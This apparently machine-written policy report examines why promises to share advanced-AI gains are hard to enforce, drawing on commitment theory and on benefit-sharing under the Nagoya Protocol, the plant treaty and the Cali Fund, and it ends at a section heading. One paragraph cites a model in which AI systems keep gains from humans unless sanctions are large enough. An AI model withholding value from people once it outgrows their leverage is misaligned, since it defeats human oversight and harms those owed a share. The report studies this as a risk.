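# Making promises to share the gains of advanced AI credible and enforceable

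## Why promises to share future gains are hard to believe

Benefit sharing means that those who gain from a resource or technology pass part of the gain to others. States have written it into treaties on genetic resources, deep seabed minerals and the Moon. Those who have called for sharing the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) include the United Nations' AI Advisory Body and two leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clare, Manning and Dennis in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a report from the research organisation GovAI.

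Promises to share the gains from advanced AI are hard to believe even when the people who make them are sincere. Most of the gains still lie in the future, so a promise to share them costs almost nothing to make today but will cost a great deal to keep if the gains arrive. By then, whoever made the promise will also be richer and harder to force to keep it.

### Access and outcomes

Sharing access means letting others use the thing itself, such as a virus sample, a vaccine licence, an AI model or computing power. Volvo did this with the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959. The company filed an open patent, so other manufacturers could fit the belt without paying royalties. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts this with the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family of London barber-surgeons hid from other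 practitioners for more than three generations.

Sharing outcomes means giving others part of what something produces, such as money, company shares or finished doses of a vaccine. For example, an employer shares outcomes when it pays its staff a bonus out of each year's profit. The staff receive money but no claim on the machines or patents.

These arrangements can fail in different ways. Volvo would have found it at least awkward to stop rivals from using the seat belt once they had built it into their cars. The employer, however, has to decide every year to pay the bonus. Access to an AI model through the developer's servers is more like the bonus, because the developer can switch it off.

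Scholars complain that "benefit sharing" covers several ideas at once. Morgera (2016), in *The need for an international legal concept of fair and equitable benefit-sharing*, found that international law uses the term for a treaty's objective, an obligation, a right, a safeguard and a mechanism. The benefits range from revenue to information, technical support and joint management of natural resources. The parties may be two states, a government and a community on its territory, or a community and a company. She also pointed to fragmented but growing evidence that benefit sharing rarely achieves its stated aims. Strobeyko (2026), in *When science meets sovereignty*, makes the same complaint about the concept in a study of genetic data from pathogens, and Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, call both "sharing" and "benefits" nebulous in the context of AI. A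 promisor who has undertaken only to "share the benefits" can therefore later choose the least demanding meaning, such as treating the promise as an objective, which may not give the other party anything to claim, instead of a right, which would.

In many older regimes, one side shares access and the other shares outcomes in return. A state lets researchers use its genetic resources, and the users owe it a portion of what they make from them, which it collects later. Strobeyko notes that a state may hesitate to hand over a virus sample if it expects not to be able to afford the resulting vaccine.

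### The commitment problem

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that promises have no strength of their own and bind people only "from Feare of some evill consequence upon the rupture". Economists call a version of this the time consistency problem, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out in 1977. One of their examples, as retold in the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), is a government that promises a tax cut to firms that invest. Once the firms have invested, the promise can no longer influence their decision, and keeping it only loses revenue. The government therefore has a reason to withdraw the tax cut, even if it made the promise sincerely and its aims haven't changed. Firms that expect this will hold back from investing, which leaves the government worse off too.

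The inability to commit can also hurt the promisor. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) argued that this inability is one of only two mechanisms that can explain why rational states fight when both would prefer a settlement. An AI developer may likewise want something in exchange for its promise, such as a permit, a foreign government's cooperation or public patience, but it is unlikely to get much from people who expect it to break that promise.

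A promise to share gains is even harder to believe if power will shift toward the party that made it. The economist Roger Myerson described a leader who needs active supporters to win office and motivates them with the prospect of reward. Once the leader has beaten the rivals, the supporters matter less, and the leader is tempted to ignore their claims. Similarly, an AI developer in the middle of a race needs investors, staff, electricity, customers and tolerant regulators, but may need fewer of them after it wins. The people it made promises to may also have less power by then. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the argument that the peoples of developed economies would lose the leverage they had from being essential to creating wealth.

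A credible commitment is a promise that the promisor will still have reason to keep, or no power to break, when it falls due. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) draws the same distinction between "soft" commitment devices, which change the promisor's incentives, and "hard" ones, which remove the option of going back, as when an invading army burns its boats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe the promisor will follow through. That is a weaker test, because people can believe a promise even when the promisor will have no reason to keep it and will be able to break it.

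### When a firm has reason to pay

For a firm that looks only to its own interest, the decision is a comparison of two costs. Keeping the promise costs the amount owed. Breaking it costs the expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) plus whatever the firm loses in reputation. The firm has reason to pay when

q × F + R ≥ s × P

where P is the profit, s the promised share of it, F the penalty, q the chance that someone detects the breach and collects, and R the value of the lost reputation.

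Suppose a firm promises 10% of its later profit. At a profit of 100 it owes 10. The contract sets a penalty of 12 for not paying, which looks like enough. But if the chance of detection is only 50%, the penalty is worth 6, and the firm comes out 4 ahead by breaking its word unless it expects to lose at least 4 in reputation. (This treats the 12 as everything a firm pays when caught. If it had to pay the original 10 as well, the expected cost would be 11 and the promise would just about hold.)

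A 50% chance of detection may be too high. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) concludes that only one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. It studied former clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which came under extra scrutiny after the auditor collapsed. Defaulting on a public pledge is not fraud and is probably easier to notice, though a firm that understates its profit in order to owe less is doing something close to fraud. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to 4, a third of the full penalty of 12.

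If the profit rises a hundredfold, to 10,000, the firm owes 1,000 under the same contract. The penalty is still worth 6, so the firm's reputation would have to be worth 994 to make up the difference. A larger fixed penalty would help only up to the level of profit the drafters planned for, and with advanced AI it is very hard to know what level to plan for.

| | Profit of 100 | Profit of 10,000 |
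|---|---|---|
| Amount owed (10% of profit) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expected cost of a fixed penalty of 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Expected cost of a penalty of twice the amount owed | 10 | 1,000 |
| Income from a 10% shareholding already handed over, if the firm pays out all its profit | 10 | 1,000 |

A penalty set as a multiple of the debt grows with it, but deters cheating only if the multiple is at least one divided by the chance of detection. The penalty must therefore be at least twice the debt if that chance is 50%, and three times if it is one in three. Changing the original penalty of 12 to 12% of profit would not be enough, because at a 50% chance of detection the expected penalty is 6% of profit, less than the 10% owed. Ordinary contract damages fall short for the same reason. If a court will only order the firm to pay what it already owed, a firm with an even chance of escape stands to gain by withholding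 payment. Parties cannot always write a larger sum into the contract, because courts routinely strike down stipulated damages that look like punishment rather than compensation.

The last row of the table shows a commitment that is harder to evade. Suppose the firm gives 10% of its shares to an independent holder at the outset, when they are worth little. The holder then receives a tenth of whatever the firm pays out, at any level of profit, and the arrangement depends little on detecting a breach. To keep the money, the firm would have to take something away from an owner, whereas before it only had to withhold payment. The firm could still avoid sharing its gains by retaining its profits indefinitely, moving them to an affiliate, or issuing cheap new shares to insiders to dilute the 10% stake. Shares already handed over are safer than a penalty, but how much safer depends on who controls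 the firm.

The remaining safeguard is reputation, which might matter more as a firm grows because it has more to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that the threat of losing repeat custom may be the cheapest way to make firms honour their promises, cheaper than detailed contracts and lawsuits. But this threat works best when the people let down are the people who would otherwise buy again. Most beneficiaries of a promise to humanity are not repeat customers, and customers may well stay with the firm that has the best model even if it breaks its pledge.

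Formal modelling gives some support to voluntary pledges. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models teams that race to develop AI and can pledge to act safely. Teams can also pledge and then cheat. Pledges still led to socially beneficial outcomes when the other team or an outside institution punished those who broke them. But these pledges are about safety, and the punishment slows the cheat down while the race is still on. A pledge to share profits falls due when the race may be over. By then, it may be impossible to slow the winner, and doing so may not help the people it owes.

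This is a reason to settle the terms early. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which models relations between people and AI systems, contains nearly the same condition as the one above: a population of AIs that leaves a share to humans is stable only if the expected sanction is at least as large as that share. Its analysis favours making commitments while humans still have leverage. Because the model concerns AI systems rather than firms, the parallel extends only to the arithmetic and the timing. Committing early is difficult because people have the most leverage when they know least about how large the gains will be or what form they will take.

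### What AI developers have said, and how much is at stake

Some of the best-known statements by AI leaders are proposals for public policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that governments should tax capital rather than labour and use the money to "directly distribute ownership and wealth to citizens". Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a large universal basic income might be enough, but suspected it would be only a small part of the answer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes both statements, neither of which obliges a company to pay anyone. Other undertakings concern the companies' own wealth. OpenAI has a foundation that holds shares in it, and Anthropic has announced a Public Benefit Fund. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes the Windfall Clause, a proposed contract under which developers would commit to donating a significant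 portion of any extremely large profits.

The case for worrying about these promises now rests on who would receive the gains from AI by default. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Income from work is spread fairly widely, because everyone has one brain and nobody can accumulate more, but ownership is more concentrated. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, they report 0.42 for income before redistribution in the United States, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, with ownership of technology start-ups even more concentrated. As machines replace labour, income shifts from work to ownership. In their framework, the share of income going to physical capital, such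 as computing hardware and robots, eventually approaches 100%.

According to the same paper, from September 2026, the computing power devoted to frontier models doubles every six months, a pace that multiplies it a hundredfold in a little over three years. Profits may not grow as fast as computing power, but that pace makes the hundredfold rise in the example seem less far-fetched. Growiec and colleagues also judge that the economic effects of AI outside narrow uses such as coding have so far been disappointing, and they treat full automation as a plausible scenario, not a forecast. If they are right, it still costs little to promise a share of future gains.

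Markets might spread much of the benefit of advanced AI without any promise. Clare and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, hundreds of millions of times in all, and that the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. This is a serious objection to some access schemes, but it has less force against promises to share outcomes, because a cheap model does not give its user any of the developer's profit. Wiaterek and Snoeij add that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from such technology, not just to have the opportunity, but they leave open which institutions would deliver that benefit.

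### Five questions for any promise

The condition for keeping a promise depends on facts that vary greatly between arrangements. Answering the same five questions identifies these facts, whether the arrangement concerns plant seeds, vaccines, or shares in an AI company.

1. What triggers the duty? The trigger is the measurable event that turns a promise into a duty to pay or deliver. In the example it was profit, which a firm can reduce on paper by spending more or by booking income elsewhere. A promise to "share widely" with no trigger never falls due at all.

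2. Who holds the asset meanwhile? If the promisor holds it, the beneficiaries depend on a later decision to part with it. If an independent body holds it, the promisor would have to get it back.

3. Who can check? The answer largely fixes the chance of detection, and with it the size of penalty that would be enough. Someone needs access to the accounts, or to whatever else shows that the trigger has occurred.

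4. Who can enforce? This covers standing, meaning the legal right to bring a claim when the promisor breaks the promise, and the remedy, meaning what a court or other body can then order. The remedy may be damages or specific performance, which is an order to do what was promised. A promise addressed to all of humanity can leave nobody in particular with standing.

5. Who can change the terms? A promisor who can rewrite the promise alone has kept the power to break it lawfully. Yet terms that nobody can change are a hazard of their own when events take an unexpected turn. Kydland and Prescott's successors met this difficulty in monetary policy, and the usual answer there was to delegate decisions to independent central bankers with a stated objective. An older example is the English crown, which before the revolution of 1688 could not credibly promise to repay its debts. Afterwards Parliament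 had much more control over spending and judges no longer served at the king's pleasure, so the king could not alter the bargain by himself.

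## Genetic resources: case-by-case contracts under the Nagoya Protocol

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a country gives researchers and companies access to its plants, animals and microbes in return for a negotiated share of what they earn. Governments adopted the treaty in May 1992, and it took effect at the end of 1993. It now has 196 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). *The Realized Benefits from Bioprospecting* (Miller, 2015) describes the usual view before the treaty, which was that biological resources were a common heritage, open to all countries without restriction. The Convention instead treats them as the sovereign possession of the country where they occur.

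The treaty does not specify how much users must share. It calls for sharing "in a fair and equitable way" on "mutually agreed terms" and leaves the two sides to settle what that means in each case. The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty that governments adopted in 2010 and that took effect in 2014, sets out a procedure for these deals. It also gives the countries where users work a role in policing compliance.

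### From sample to checkpoint

Suppose a German company wants to test an Ethiopian plant for use in a skin cream. To get Ethiopia's prior informed consent, it first applies to the authority that Ethiopia has designated and explains what it wants to collect and why. If a local community holds rights over the plant, or has knowledge of its use that the company wants to exploit, the company also needs the community's consent. Countries may waive the requirement. According to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), 74 parties require consent in some or all cases and 21 have decided not to.

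The two sides then negotiate a contract, called mutually agreed terms, that sets the price. One Ethiopian agreement combined $50,000 upfront, a licence fee of $2,000 a year and a royalty of 3.5% of net profits. The royalty would exceed the upfront payment only after the user had made more than $1.4 million in profit. Contracts can also cover patents, training and sharing research results.

Ethiopia next issues a permit and posts a copy on the Access and Benefit-Sharing Clearing-House, a public website. Once posted, the permit becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance, as Plant Success' *Certificate of Compliance with the Nagoya Protocol Fact Sheet* (2022) explains. The certificate is evidence that the user had consent and agreed terms, but not that the user has kept to those terms.

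The Nagoya Protocol requires countries to ensure that genetic resources used on their territory were obtained lawfully, and to designate checkpoints, which are offices that ask users for proof. These may be patent offices, customs posts, research funders or agencies that approve products for sale. The European Union asks for proof twice, during research and at the final stage of product development. A checkpoint can report to the country of origin by publishing a "checkpoint communiqué". The first came from Germany and concerned research on ants from South Africa, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Countries issue reports on use of genetic resources, ratify Nagoya Protocol*.

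If the company sells its cream and doesn't pay, Ethiopia still has to enforce the contract.

### Merck and INBio: a fee but no royalty

The best-known contract is older than the Convention. In September 1991 the American drug company Merck made a deal with Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute (INBio), a private non-profit. INBio would supply chemical extracts from wild plants, insects and microorganisms. Merck would fund two years of research and sampling, provide training, and pay a royalty, at a secret rate, on any resulting product. Utne Reader's *Pharmaceutical Giant Shares the Wealth* put the research and sampling budget at $1.14 million. The parties renewed the agreement three times, and the research ran until 1999.

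INBio had hoped to earn far more than the fee. Its leaders spoke of 10 to 20 major new drugs and of earning more than the $300 million a year Costa Rica made from coffee. It had promised half its royalties to the agency that manages the country's protected areas. Hammond (2015), in *Amid controversy and irony, Costa Rica's INBio surrenders biodiversity collections and lands*, a critical account for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that this income never came. By 2015 INBio could no longer afford to maintain its collections. The government took them over and agreed to buy the institute's theme park for $9.35 million, about eight times the fee in Merck's original contract.

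A fixed fee and a royalty divide the risk differently. Lesser and Krattiger give an example with illustrative figures in a 2007 handbook chapter. A country charges $50 a sample, enough to cover its costs, plus a 5% royalty, which would pay $25 million on a drug with lifetime sales of $500 million. But only one sample in 12,000 leads to a product, so the expected royalty is about $2,000 a sample, and it arrives ten years later. If the country discounts the future at 15% a year, that royalty is worth about $500 now, so each sample is worth about $550 including the fee.

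The country could instead ask for $200 a sample upfront. The company would then pay earlier and lose that money if nothing turned up, so in the example it cuts the royalty to 3%. Each sample is now worth about $500 to the country, 9% less than before. That seems a small loss in exchange for a guaranteed payment, because even a country that supplies all 12,000 samples has a 37% chance that none leads to a product, if each sample's chances are independent.

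The real odds may have been worse than one in 12,000. According to Miller, the US National Cancer Institute screened more than 50,000 plant samples over about twenty years, which at those odds should have yielded about four products. He reports that the screening boom of the 1980s and 1990s produced no new drugs. He suggests that testing crude plant extracts may have missed useful compounds, and that some discoveries may have needed more time.

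Miller attributes the missing royalties mainly to there being very few marketable discoveries. If so, Merck did not break its promise to INBio, because the event that would have triggered the royalty never happened. Even an enforceable royalty can pay nothing, which is a good reason for a poor country to take at least part of its share in advance.

### Hoodia and Jeevani: paying for traditional knowledge

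The San of southern Africa have long eaten hoodia, a succulent, to stave off hunger and thirst. In 1995 South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state body, patented the use of the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds without the San's consent. It licensed the patent in 1998 to a British firm, Phytopharm, which sold development rights to Pfizer for $21 million, according to SouthAfrica.info's *Indigenous plant benefits San*. *The Commercial Development of Hoodia*, a case study on the Convention's website, cites a newspaper report that the CSIR had told Phytopharm that the San, who numbered about 100,000, "no longer existed". The CSIR began to negotiate with the San only after the British press took up the story in 2001.

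The CSIR offered the San 3% of its royalties, and the San asked for 10%. In March 2003 they settled on 6%, plus 8% of the CSIR's milestone income, which Phytopharm paid when development reached agreed stages. Both shares came out of what the CSIR received, so the companies gave up nothing. The San's royalty came to less than 0.03% of net sales, or less than $300,000 a year on a product with annual sales of $1 billion. Their contract with the CSIR gave them no claim on Phytopharm or Pfizer, the firms that would make most of the profit, and they agreed not to contest the patent or approach either firm for more money.

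Kahn reported on the news site SciDev.Net that the San could expect milestone payments of $1 million to $1.5 million over four years, and no royalties before 2008. Pfizer dropped out after closing its natural-products group, and the consumer goods company Unilever took its place in 2004. When the San's trust began work, around 2005, it had received 560,000 rand, against a forecast of 8 to 12 million. *Unilever gives up on hoodia, but Phytopharm remains optimistic* (Jeremy, 2008) relays a newspaper report that Unilever had also abandoned hoodia by the end of 2008.

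By 2006, other traders were shipping more than 600 tons of harvested hoodia a year for diet pills, bars and drinks, and many of them implied a connection with the San. The CSIR's patent covered only the plant's extract, so that contract did not oblige these sellers to pay.

The San later negotiated a separate agreement with South African growers, who would pay 24 rand for every kilogram of dried hoodia. The levy was due before the authorities issued an export permit. This arrangement is much stronger than a royalty on distant sales, because a lawful exporter can't ship the goods first and decide later whether to pay. But the levy didn't reach the many smugglers.

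The Kani, a tribal community in the Indian state of Kerala, received royalties. Some of them told scientists at a state botanical institute about a plant that relieved fatigue, and the institute developed it into a drug called Jeevani. In the mid-1990s it licensed Jeevani to a pharmacy company for 1 million rupees and a 2% royalty. Down To Earth's *The Kani learning* reports that the institute decided to give the Kani half of the fee and royalties. Their trust received 500,000 rupees in 1999 and about 150,000 a year in royalties until 2008. If the royalties also began in 1999, the total was around 2 million rupees, about $45,000.

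The royalties arrived partly because a herbal tonic takes much less time to bring to market than a pharmaceutical. But the sums were small and the arrangement was fragile. The licence, published by WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization), was between the institute and the company and ran for seven years. The Hindu reported that the company withdrew in 2008 after trouble obtaining the plant. The trust also faced allegations of financial mismanagement, and its vice-president has since said that the trust has a zero balance, according to The South First's *Dark side of Kerala's miracle plant story*.

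### How much money has flowed

Three contracts can't show how the whole system performs. The best evidence is the Secretariat's review, which draws mainly on reports that 96 governments had submitted by March 2026. It estimates that countries have received about $53 million since the Protocol took effect in 2014, or roughly $5 million a year worldwide. More than four-fifths of the total went to India ($34.6 million), Costa Rica ($5.3 million) and South Africa ($4.6 million).

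The estimate is rough. Only 23 countries gave figures, and some were ambiguous, so the Secretariat took the midpoint between the highest and lowest interpretations. Many governments have no system for tracking payments. South Korea keeps them confidential to protect trade secrets, and South Africa's figure leaves out money paid directly to people who harvest plants. The true total is therefore probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to approach what INBio alone had hoped to earn.

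More countries reported access fees and other upfront payments (22) than milestone payments, royalties or licence fees (12). Costa Rica said that its early contracts with pharmaceutical companies had brought little, and that it had since turned to cosmetics, herbal medicines and supplements, which reach the market sooner.

The paperwork has grown faster than the money.

| | February 2018 | March 2026 |
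|---|---|---|
| Parties to the Protocol | 105 | 142 |
| Parties that have issued permits | 19 | 64 |
| Certificates of compliance published | 146 | 6,269 |
| Parties with at least one checkpoint | 29 | 65 |
| Checkpoint communiqués published | 0 | 371 |

Governments reported issuing about 24,253 permits, nearly four times the number of certificates. Some of these are ordinary export permits that could never become certificates, and others have not yet been uploaded. There are only 371 communiqués, one for every 17 certificates. That is very few after all these years, even though many samples never leave the country or never lead to anything. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (2026) told a meeting in Nairobi in August that it was concerned about the "moderate progress" in putting the Protocol into practice.

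Much of the burden falls on researchers, who complain that every country has different rules, that the information on the Clearing-House is out of date and that authorities are slow to reply. The Secretariat records these complaints but does not estimate the cost. Most permits are for non-commercial research, so most of the researchers affected will probably never have profits to share. Some countries have responded by simplifying the procedure. Malaysia accepts a declaration of non-commercial purpose instead of a full benefit-sharing agreement, and Costa Rica is considering a bill that would require consent only for commercial projects.

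### Why providers struggle to collect

The usual contract leaves the provider in a weak position on most of the five questions. The trigger is a sale or a profit, which may come a decade or more after the sample left the country. The user keeps the accounts and, in the meantime, holds the material, the research results and usually any patent.

Neither side can rewrite the contract alone, but the user can change how it uses the sample. A university may collect a plant for basic research under a simple permit and later find a commercial use for it. Several governments told the Secretariat that they don't know how to handle this change of intent.

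It can also be very hard to prove where a product came from. Hoodia grows in more than one country, and old collections hold specimens whose origin nobody recorded. Miller points out that when a chemist copies only part of a plant's molecule into a synthetic drug, it may not even be apparent that a natural product contributed.

Checkpoints were supposed to make up for the distance between the provider and the user, but fewer than half of the parties have one, and only 33 have checkpoints that collected or received any information from users during the reporting period. The United States, where Merck and Pfizer are based, has never joined the Convention. Where nobody asks users for information, the chance of detecting a violation is close to zero, so a penalty would have to be enormous to deter one.

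Even active checkpoints struggle to establish which cases the rules cover. Britain built an automated tool that assessed 62,973 research projects to pick out those that might fall under the rules, because its staff couldn't have read them all. Germany asked several provider countries whether their laws applied to particular cases, and some never answered. It had to drop those proceedings, although the users may well have broken the law.

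Only 19 countries reported dealing with any breach of the access rules. Most users may be complying, or breaches may be going undetected; the figures are consistent with either. The consequences for those caught have been mild. Germany imposed fines in two cases and otherwise let users produce the missing documents afterwards. Britain has sent 12 advisory letters. Users who expect nothing worse than having to file the paperwork late lose little by waiting to see whether anyone asks for it.

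These penalties also apply to using a resource without permission, not to failing to pay royalties. To recover an unpaid royalty, a provider must discover the sale, trace the product to its own sample, and bring a claim, probably abroad, against a company with far more money for lawyers. The royalty may be too small to justify the effort. At Ethiopia's 3.5% rate, a company that makes $100,000 a year in profit from a product would owe $3,500 a year.

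### Training, laboratories and national control

Defenders of the system object that royalties are the wrong measure. Negotiators came to count training, equipment and joint research as benefits, as well as money. The Secretariat counts 59 countries that received non-monetary benefits, against 28 that received payments. Malawi, for example, obtained laboratory training in genomic analysis and funding for several doctoral students.

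Miller makes the fullest case for this view. He describes programmes that renovated a pharmaceutical research centre in Madagascar, taught its staff to test plant extracts against malaria and subsidised mosquito nets in coastal villages, where malaria among children then fell sharply. Above all, he credits the Convention with making international research collaboration fairer. Miller works for the Missouri Botanical Garden, which took part in several such programmes, so he is not a neutral judge. Some of the work he describes was part of a US government programme that began in 1986, six years before the Convention, and public research budgets paid for much of it. The Convention probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much.

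A clear advantage of promising non-monetary benefits is that the user delivers them while the research is under way and still needs the provider's cooperation. Nobody can take back a chemist's training if the drug later fails, or withhold it if the drug succeeds. But the value of these benefits doesn't rise with the user's profits. A laboratory course that is a fair return for a sample that leads nowhere is a very poor one if the sample leads to a billion-dollar drug.

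National control was an aim in its own right. During decolonisation, newly independent states claimed permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and Strobeyko reads the access rules as an extension of that claim to genetic resources. These rules let a country refuse foreign collectors, set conditions or require a local partner. They also give it some leverage over people who want to return. Kiribati, for example, bars researchers who break its rules from working there again. This resembles the threat of losing repeat custom that Klein and Leffler described. It should work best on universities and botanical gardens, which return year after year, and less well on a company that already has the one sample it needs.

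### Sequence data removes the need for a sample

Every step of the Nagoya procedure starts from a physical sample, which users increasingly don't need. Scientists routinely upload digital sequence information (genetic sequences stored as data) to public databases. A company can download the sequence of a useful gene, order a synthetic copy and build a product from it without touching the organism. In many countries, it then doesn't need to ask for consent or sign terms, and has no permit to show at a checkpoint.

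A growing number of states have tried to close this gap by extending their access laws to data. Strobeyko, who reviewed 14 national laws, argues that control at the point of access works poorly for data. Sequences cross borders in bulk, so a project that compares samples from forty countries could need forty negotiations. A firm that dislikes one country's conditions may find a comparable sequence from a country that imposes none, so a country that enforces its rules strictly may just lose users to other countries.

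Strobeyko writes about pathogens, where delay can lead to deaths, but a plant gene is as easy to copy as a viral one. He would leave access to the data open and attach the duty to share benefits to later events that are easier to see, such as a publication, a patent or a product launch. This would weaken each country's control over its own resources, which the Convention aimed to protect, but improve its chance of being paid. The Convention's parties had already moved partly in this direction with the Cali Fund, which pools payments from companies that use sequence data.

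## Genetic resources: pooled payments under the plant treaty and the Cali Fund

Users can make a standard payment into a common fund instead of negotiating a contract for every sample. Governments set the rate in advance and decide how to divide the money. A company that has combined material from forty countries then makes one payment, and no country has to track what happened to its own sample.

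Three treaties now provide for funds of this kind, covering crop seeds, sequence data and life in the high seas. They differ mainly in what they charge for and whether payment is mandatory.

### One contract for 64 crops

Pooling suits crops because breeders constantly cross varieties from different places. A new wheat may have dozens of ancestors from many countries, with no practical way to work out what each country deserves. Governments therefore agreed in 2001 on the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which puts 64 food and forage crops into a shared system. A breeder who wants seed from the system accepts a standard material transfer agreement, a contract that sets the conditions for supplying a biological sample and has the same terms for everyone.

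The price is 0.77% of sales of any resulting variety (1.1% less a 30% deduction). A company that sells $10 million of such seed a year would owe $77,000. It can instead pay 0.5% of all its sales of that crop for ten years, which is cheaper if more than about two-thirds of those sales would otherwise be charged at 0.77%.

The full rate is compulsory only if the company prevents others from using the new variety for further research and breeding. If it leaves the variety open, payment is voluntary. The reasoning is that a company that shares its variety has already given something back, while one that closes it off should share the proceeds.

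However, the companies that would have to pay largely control whether payment is triggered. A patent usually restricts further breeding. Plant breeders' rights, the usual form of protection in Europe, stop rivals from selling the same seed but let them breed from it, so a company that relies on these rights keeps its exclusive sales and owes nothing. A company that wants a patent can try to avoid payment by looking for similar material in its own collection, or in a seed bank in a country that hasn't joined the treaty.

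Enforcement under the plant treaty is better than under the Nagoya Protocol, at least in principle. When a user breaks the contract, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization can act for the shared system and take the dispute to arbitration, so no country has to pursue a foreign seed company by itself. But arbitrators can award only what the contract makes payable, and companies have mostly arranged to owe nothing.

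Breeding a variety takes about a decade, so nobody could have expected much money at first. The vegetable seed company Nunhems made the first sizeable payment in 2018, about $119,000 on ten varieties. At the standard rate, that corresponds to sales of about $15 million, in a world seed market worth tens of billions a year. By then governments had given the same fund more than $20 million. Each year Norway contributes the equivalent of 0.1% of the value of the seed sold there, so its taxpayers are covering a charge that might have fallen on seed companies.

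Negotiators spent six years trying to fix the treaty's payment system. Under their plan, a company could subscribe to the system by paying a small percentage of all its seed sales, whichever form of protection it used. The talks collapsed in Rome in November 2019, largely because governments couldn't agree on whether users of sequence data should pay too. The talks resumed in 2022.

### The Cali Fund's rates

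The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity took up sequence data separately, and at a 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, they agreed to create a fund for it. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. Their decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), contains the rules.

The Cali Fund's contribution terms apply mainly to large companies, meaning those that exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Each year, such a company should contribute 1% of its profit or 0.1% of its revenue, as an "indicative rate". The listed sectors include drugs, cosmetics, food supplements, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, laboratory equipment and information services, including AI. Public universities and databases don't have to contribute, and neither do companies that make no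 direct or indirect use of genetic sequence data. At least half the money should support indigenous peoples and local communities.

Suppose a cosmetics company has $1 billion in revenue and $150 million in profit. It would contribute $1 million based on revenue or $1.5 million based on profit. The decision doesn't specify who chooses the basis. If companies can choose, those with profit margins above 10% will choose revenue, and those making a loss will choose profit and pay nothing.

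Mongabay's *UN biodiversity Decision 16/2 is unencumbered by economic thinking* (2025) points out another oddity of basing payments on revenue. The payment on $1 billion in sales is the same $1 million whether or not the product is patented, although a patent holder can charge far more than the product costs to make. Profit would be a better measure of what a company has gained but is easier to manipulate, according to a London School of Economics study quoted in von Kries's *New Pathways towards Sharing Benefits from the Use of Digital Sequence Information* (2026). The study adds that probably only tax authorities have full data on profits.

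Companies are not required to pay into the Cali Fund. Von Kries, who works for Germany's nature conservation agency and took part in the negotiations, sees a strong expectation in the wording that companies "should" contribute, but concludes that the decision isn't legally binding. Governments are only "invited" to encourage companies to pay. Negotiators sometimes call this provision the "Japan paragraph" because Japan opposed compulsory payment. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) attributes the voluntary terms to corporate lobbyists.

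### Receipts of $7,085

Five months after the launch, no company had paid anything, as Dwyer reported in *Revealed* (2025). The first contribution came in November 2025, when TierraViva AI, a British start-up, gave $1,000. The British government called this a "major milestone", according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. The Cali Fund's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records the $1,000, $7 in interest and $10 in administrative fees, which left $997.

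By 20 October 2026 the total had reached $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The other two payers were Prozomix, also British, with $5,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM, with $1,085. Two more companies had pledged a total of $3,571. The fund's designers had suggested it might raise $1 billion a year, and Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, write that the UN hoped for between $1 billion and $10 billion.

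The payers also seem to be much smaller than the companies the fund was meant for. A company exactly at the sales and profit thresholds would contribute $50,000 on either measure, ten times the largest payment so far.

The drug industry blames the design of the rules. Its international federation told the Convention that the rates were "commercially unrealistic", that governments had set them without proper analysis, and that the fund overlaps with existing law. This last objection has some merit. Berman and Van Vooren (2025), in *Access and benefit sharing*, count at least 39 national laws that already apply to sequence data, and cite a case study in which developing one Covid-19 vaccine required more than 250 sequences. (Van Vooren often advises drug companies on these rules.) A company that pays into the fund receives a certificate that it has shared its monetary benefits for the year.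 But the decision leaves national laws in place, so a country could still demand its own payment for the same data.

A certificate that every country recognised would meet this objection. The federation asked for such a guarantee, but according to Sherrington and Healy it also wanted companies to be free to choose how much to contribute, and a guarantee that payment would stay voluntary. Neither of these further demands is necessary to prevent double payment, which suggests that many companies would hold back contributions even if governments solved that problem.

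Governments were supposed to settle the thresholds and rates when they met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The conference president's draft, also titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, only reaffirmed the indicative rates and passed the open questions to a new working group. It would let the fund pay out before the next conference only if receipts reached $150 million, about 21,000 times the total so far. Three drug companies with annual sales of $50 billion each could cover that in a year by paying 0.1% of sales. Governments approved all the major texts in Yerevan, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The rates will probably remain a suggestion until the next conference, in Quito in 2028.

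### The high seas: governments pay first

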